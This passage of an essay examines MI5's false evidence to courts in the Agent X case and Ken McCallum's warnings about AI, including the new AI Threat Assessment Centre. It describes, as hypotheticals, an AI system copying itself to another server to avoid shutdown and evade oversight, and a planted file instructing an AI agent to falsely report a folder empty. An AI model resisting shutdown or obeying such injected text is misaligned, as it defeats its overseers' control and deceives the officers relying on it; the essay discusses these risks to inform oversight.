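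Deputy Commissioner Sir John Goldring, who led the independent investigation, reported in July 2026 and found "serious and systemic failures", according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). The officer who spoke to the journalist knew throughout what he had done but did not report it, and others in MI5 knew too. MI5's lawyers assumed that everyone who contributed to its witness statements understood their legal duties, so they did not explain them. Leveson said that failures of candour "undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability".

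All of this makes an assurance about AI less convincing when outsiders have to take it on trust, though it isn't evidence that MI5 has misused AI. An inspector checking whether a classifier is accurate needs reliable test results from MI5. AI should be easier to inspect than a phone call to a journalist in one respect, because software can automatically record who ran each search, when and for what. But the false account about X was exposed because the journalist knew what MI5 had told him. Nobody outside MI5 takes part in a search of its data, so there might be no one to contradict a false account given to an inspector.

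The Tribunal's response may help with this. In the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal’s judgment on MI5’s false evidence*, Beth's lawyers explain that public bodies and their lawyers owe the courts an enhanced duty of candour in secret hearings. The Commissioner may also make unannounced inspections to check their evidence. Inspectors could compare what MI5 had told a court about a search tool with the tool's logs.

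The BBC wanted the courts to go further, arguing that MI5 had misled them "deliberately and repeatedly" and that MI5 and three of its officers had met the threshold for contempt of court, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Sir James Eadie, MI5's barrister, apologised unreservedly but maintained that the errors were not deliberate.

On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings would not be in the public interest, though it left open the possibility of a criminal case if the police found enough evidence. McCallum repeated his apology the same day. Green, in *Spies and judges*, found parts of the decision unconvincing. The judges had said that a fine would take money from fighting terrorism, but Green pointed out that courts regularly fine water companies that could have spent the money on preventing pollution. He accepted that the court could not simply adopt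 Goldring's findings as its own. He also thought a prosecution unlikely, because prosecutors must apply their own public interest test and would probably follow the court's view.

The government says it plans to tighten oversight of MI5, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026). McCallum has set up a wider programme of changes in response to the failings, and Leveson has said he will report again if MI5 makes too little progress on it.

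## His warnings about AI beside MI5's use of it

McCallum praised MI5's AI tools in October 2025 in the middle of a warning about AI. Near the end of his speech, he turned to "one last risk I can't ignore" and briefly described how terrorists and hostile states use AI, how his own officers use it, and what future AI systems might do without anyone directing them. A year later, he said more about the dangers and announced a new centre to assess them.

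### The warning of 2025

According to the text from the Hull & Humber Chamber of Commerce, McCallum began with misuse, saying that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance of targets, and that states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber attacks. Propaganda is probably the easiest of these. Farah Pandith, in her response for the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that any militant group with internet access can now produce highly personalised content. She gave the example of Islamic State supporters who, after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue, made a news programme with an AI-generated presenter in combat fatigues.

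After his examples of the gun and the buried phrase, McCallum discussed AI systems that might one day act on their own and "evade human oversight and control". Such a system pursues a task without a person directing each step. Suppose a company gives one access to its servers and the job of keeping a website running. The system might copy itself to another server because a shutdown would stop it from doing the job. The owners could then switch off the original and leave the copy running. Nobody designed the system to cause trouble, which fits McCallum's remark that AI might never "mean" us harm and could still cause it.

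He qualified the warning heavily. He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype, that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and that he was, on the whole, a "tech optimist". But he thought it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm. Insurance Journal still mentioned the *Terminator* films in its report.

The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* reported that British spies had begun work on the problem. McCallum himself was vaguer, saying that people would expect MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be "thinking deeply, today" about it, and adding, "We're on the case". His words could describe anything from a few analysts reading research papers to a large programme.

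### What he added in 2026

In October 2026 McCallum said that AI was "supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders" (Reuters, *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK*, 2026). A model that finds flaws in software can help both sides. Attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, but defenders have to write a fix and get people to install it. Defenders do better when they find the flaw before they release the software.

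He also said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. This is firmer than his 2025 claim because it refers to people MI5 has caught, but it shows only that they tried to use AI, not that it helped them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a building's entrances, for example, may learn no more than a street map would show. McCallum added that drones with AI brought "a new twist". One reason is that a drone that steers itself using its camera can keep flying when someone jams its radio link.

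The misuse of AI that worried McCallum most had not happened yet. Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, reported his fear that AI could change the stakes on existing bioweapons or even new ones. According to CNN, he was also concerned that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift" unless governments put effective guardrails on the technology. Such an uplift is easy to believe for fraudulent emails, where AI can do most of the work, but harder to believe for bioweapons.

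Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the *Guardian* that well-resourced groups and states were the more immediate concern. She said AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" and that would-be attackers still face barriers in know-how, materials, equipment and delivery.

An example with invented numbers shows why those barriers matter. Suppose a small group must get through four stages, with a 10% chance at each. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If AI makes success at one stage certain, that rises to 1 in 1,000. If a state laboratory has a 50% chance at that stage and 90% at each of the others, the same help raises its overall chance from about 36% to 73%. The laboratory gains far more in absolute terms, though the small group gains more in proportion. McCallum's concern is still reasonable if there are many small groups, or if AI helps with several stages at once.

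The AI Security Institute found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The finding fits Lentzos's distinction between having information and being able to use it, but it covers only the models the institute tested, and newer ones may do better.

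McCallum then described AI as a risk in itself. He said people had "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are". This is close to what researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what people intend, even when it is more capable than the people checking it. By raising it in a threat update, alongside Russia and Iran, McCallum treated it as a matter for MI5 as well as the companies that build AI. On the same day, Constantin reported, OpenAI told MPs that more incidents involving rogue AI might come to light. A year earlier, McCallum had described such risks as potential future ones.

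Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, wrote that the speech read like the script of a spy film, close to the impression McCallum had tried to avoid in 2025. Adler, who worked alongside MI5 on and off for 20 years, also argued that the agency has to protect itself in a fierce competition for public money. MI5 does have an interest in warning about threats that it would receive money to counter. This doesn't make its warnings wrong, but it is a good reason to compare them with the views of outside experts. Lentzos disagrees with McCallum more about who is likely to pose the biological risk first than about whether it exists.

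CNN's account of the speech includes no new use of AI inside MI5, which is only weak evidence that McCallum described none. The closest thing to one may be the joint work with the AI Security Institute that Khanna reported. Staying ahead of people who misuse AI could involve giving MI5's officers better tools, but it could also mean testing commercial models for dangerous abilities.

### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

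The new AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) is based within MI5. Its experts come from the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. McCallum said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities".

MI5 already had two similar centres, one for terrorism and one for state threats, according to Constantin. The terrorism centre, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), opened in 2003. It brings together analysts from the intelligence agencies, the police and government departments, and sets the UK's terrorism threat level independently of ministers. When McCallum said in 2026 that an attack was "highly likely", he was using the official definition of "severe", the second highest of the five levels.

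AITAC's analysts may find their job harder than JTAC's. JTAC can study past attacks and known groups, and assess what each group wants to do and can do. There is no past case of a terrorist bioweapon made with AI, so AITAC has to rely more on laboratory tests of models and on expert judgement. An AI system that escapes its owners' control may have no hostile intention for analysts to discover. New models also arrive every few months, so an assessment of what they can do may be out of date before ministers act on it.

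Asked how the centre would work, McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth", according to Politico Europe. Without one, departments might bring ministers competing views. A shared assessment should make it harder for a minister to pick whichever view suits an existing policy, but it can also hide disagreement among experts. If half the experts put the chance of an AI-assisted attack at 2% and the other half at 20%, an agreed figure of 11% would match nobody's estimate. The centre could avoid this by giving ministers both figures and the reasons for the gap.

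Pandith thought initiatives like AITAC made sense, but she criticised McCallum for mentioning "polarizing algorithms" on social media only in passing. She argued that he understated their part in drawing young people into extremism. These algorithms are easy to miss in an assessment of AI threats because they can do harm without terrorists controlling them or their owners losing control of them. An algorithm built to keep people watching can push a teenager towards extremist videos while working as the company intended, which may give MI5 another lead to examine.

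### Three risks in the speeches

McCallum's warnings and his account of MI5's tools involve different risks, with different remedies.

| Risk | Example | McCallum's treatment of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile people use AI | A terrorist uses a chatbot to study a target | Specific examples in 2025 and 2026 |
| AI acts against human interests | A system copies itself to avoid a shutdown | A general warning in both years |
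| MI5 makes errors or goes too far in its own use of AI | Officers investigate an innocent person because of a bad translation | A brief assurance in 2025 that it uses AI "ethically and responsibly" |

Intelligence work and safeguards that stop a model from answering dangerous questions can both help against hostile users. Neither would help much with a bad translation inside MI5, which calls for accuracy tests, trained officers and outside inspection. An AI system can also do harm while fully under control, as it would if MI5 used a face-matching tool to follow people it had no good reason to follow.

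AITAC's work, as McCallum described it, concerns threats from AI. The overseers who inspect MI5's use of data are mainly responsible for checking the tools MI5 itself uses, and a good assessment of bioweapons would not help them judge whether the agency's image search is accurate.

### Why search tools raise few worries about control

McCallum's warnings about autonomous AI are consistent with MI5's use of AI to search images for guns. An image classifier stops once it has scored a picture. It has no ongoing task and doesn't need access to other systems, and an officer can easily switch it off. Software that searches messages by meaning is much the same.

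Such tools can still miss a plot or flag an innocent person. These errors in MI5's own use are serious, but they are a separate problem from AI escaping human control. If an officer reviews each flagged item before anyone acts on it, the software can't take a harmful step by itself.

McCallum's warnings about AI are consistent with the two uses he described in 2025, as long as officers continue to review the results and MI5 uses tools that only search.

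### How growing reliance could change this

The pressure to rely more on AI is strong. The foreword to *AI and Strategic Decision Making* (2024), published by the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), warns that without AI, analysts "risk drowning in data" and missing new dangers. The warning is about intelligence assessment in general, but MI5 has the same problem with the volume of data. An agency that can't manage without AI will find it hard to stop using it when doubts arise.

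More data can also weaken human review. In the earlier invented example, checking about 10,000 flagged images took one person some 14 hours. Checking ten times as many would take nearly six days without a break. A team might respond by having a second AI system check the flags first. Officers would then see only the images that both systems flagged, and might never learn what the second one rejected.

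Officers know they must check every flag when 98 in 100 are wrong. More accurate tools create a different problem, because if 99 flags in 100 are right, officers may start approving them without looking closely and could investigate someone who was wrongly flagged.

The biggest change would come from AI agents, which choose many of their own steps. If an officer asked one to find out who a suspect met in March, it might search his messages, pick out names, look those people up in other datasets and write a summary. If that takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it has only about an 82% chance of making no mistakes. Each new name also extends the search to another person, who may have done nothing wrong. An officer doing the work by hand would have to decide whether each of those searches was justified. If the officer reads only the agent's summary, they may not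 know the searches took place.

Hostile people could also exploit such an agent, because language models sometimes mistake text in a document for instructions from the user. A suspect could leave a file on his laptop with instructions for any AI system that reads it to report that the next folder is empty. If the agent followed them, it would be acting against the officer's wishes because a hostile person had found a weakness in MI5's own use of AI, so one search would involve all three risks.

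MI5 could guard against much of this by keeping AI agents off the internet, giving them copies of data that they can't alter, and requiring an officer's approval before they open a new dataset. Every approval takes time, though, and speed is one of the main reasons for using an agent. If attackers move faster with AI, as McCallum says they do in cyber attacks, MI5 will have more reason to drop some of those approvals.

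In 2025 McCallum did not apply his warning about autonomous systems to MI5's own tools. He moved between the two subjects by saying MI5 had spent more than a century out-innovating its "human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries", which made autonomous AI sound like one more opponent outside the agency. An AI agent working on MI5's files would need human oversight too. The AI Security Institute, which already contributes experts to AITAC, could test such an agent before MI5 gave it access to real cases.
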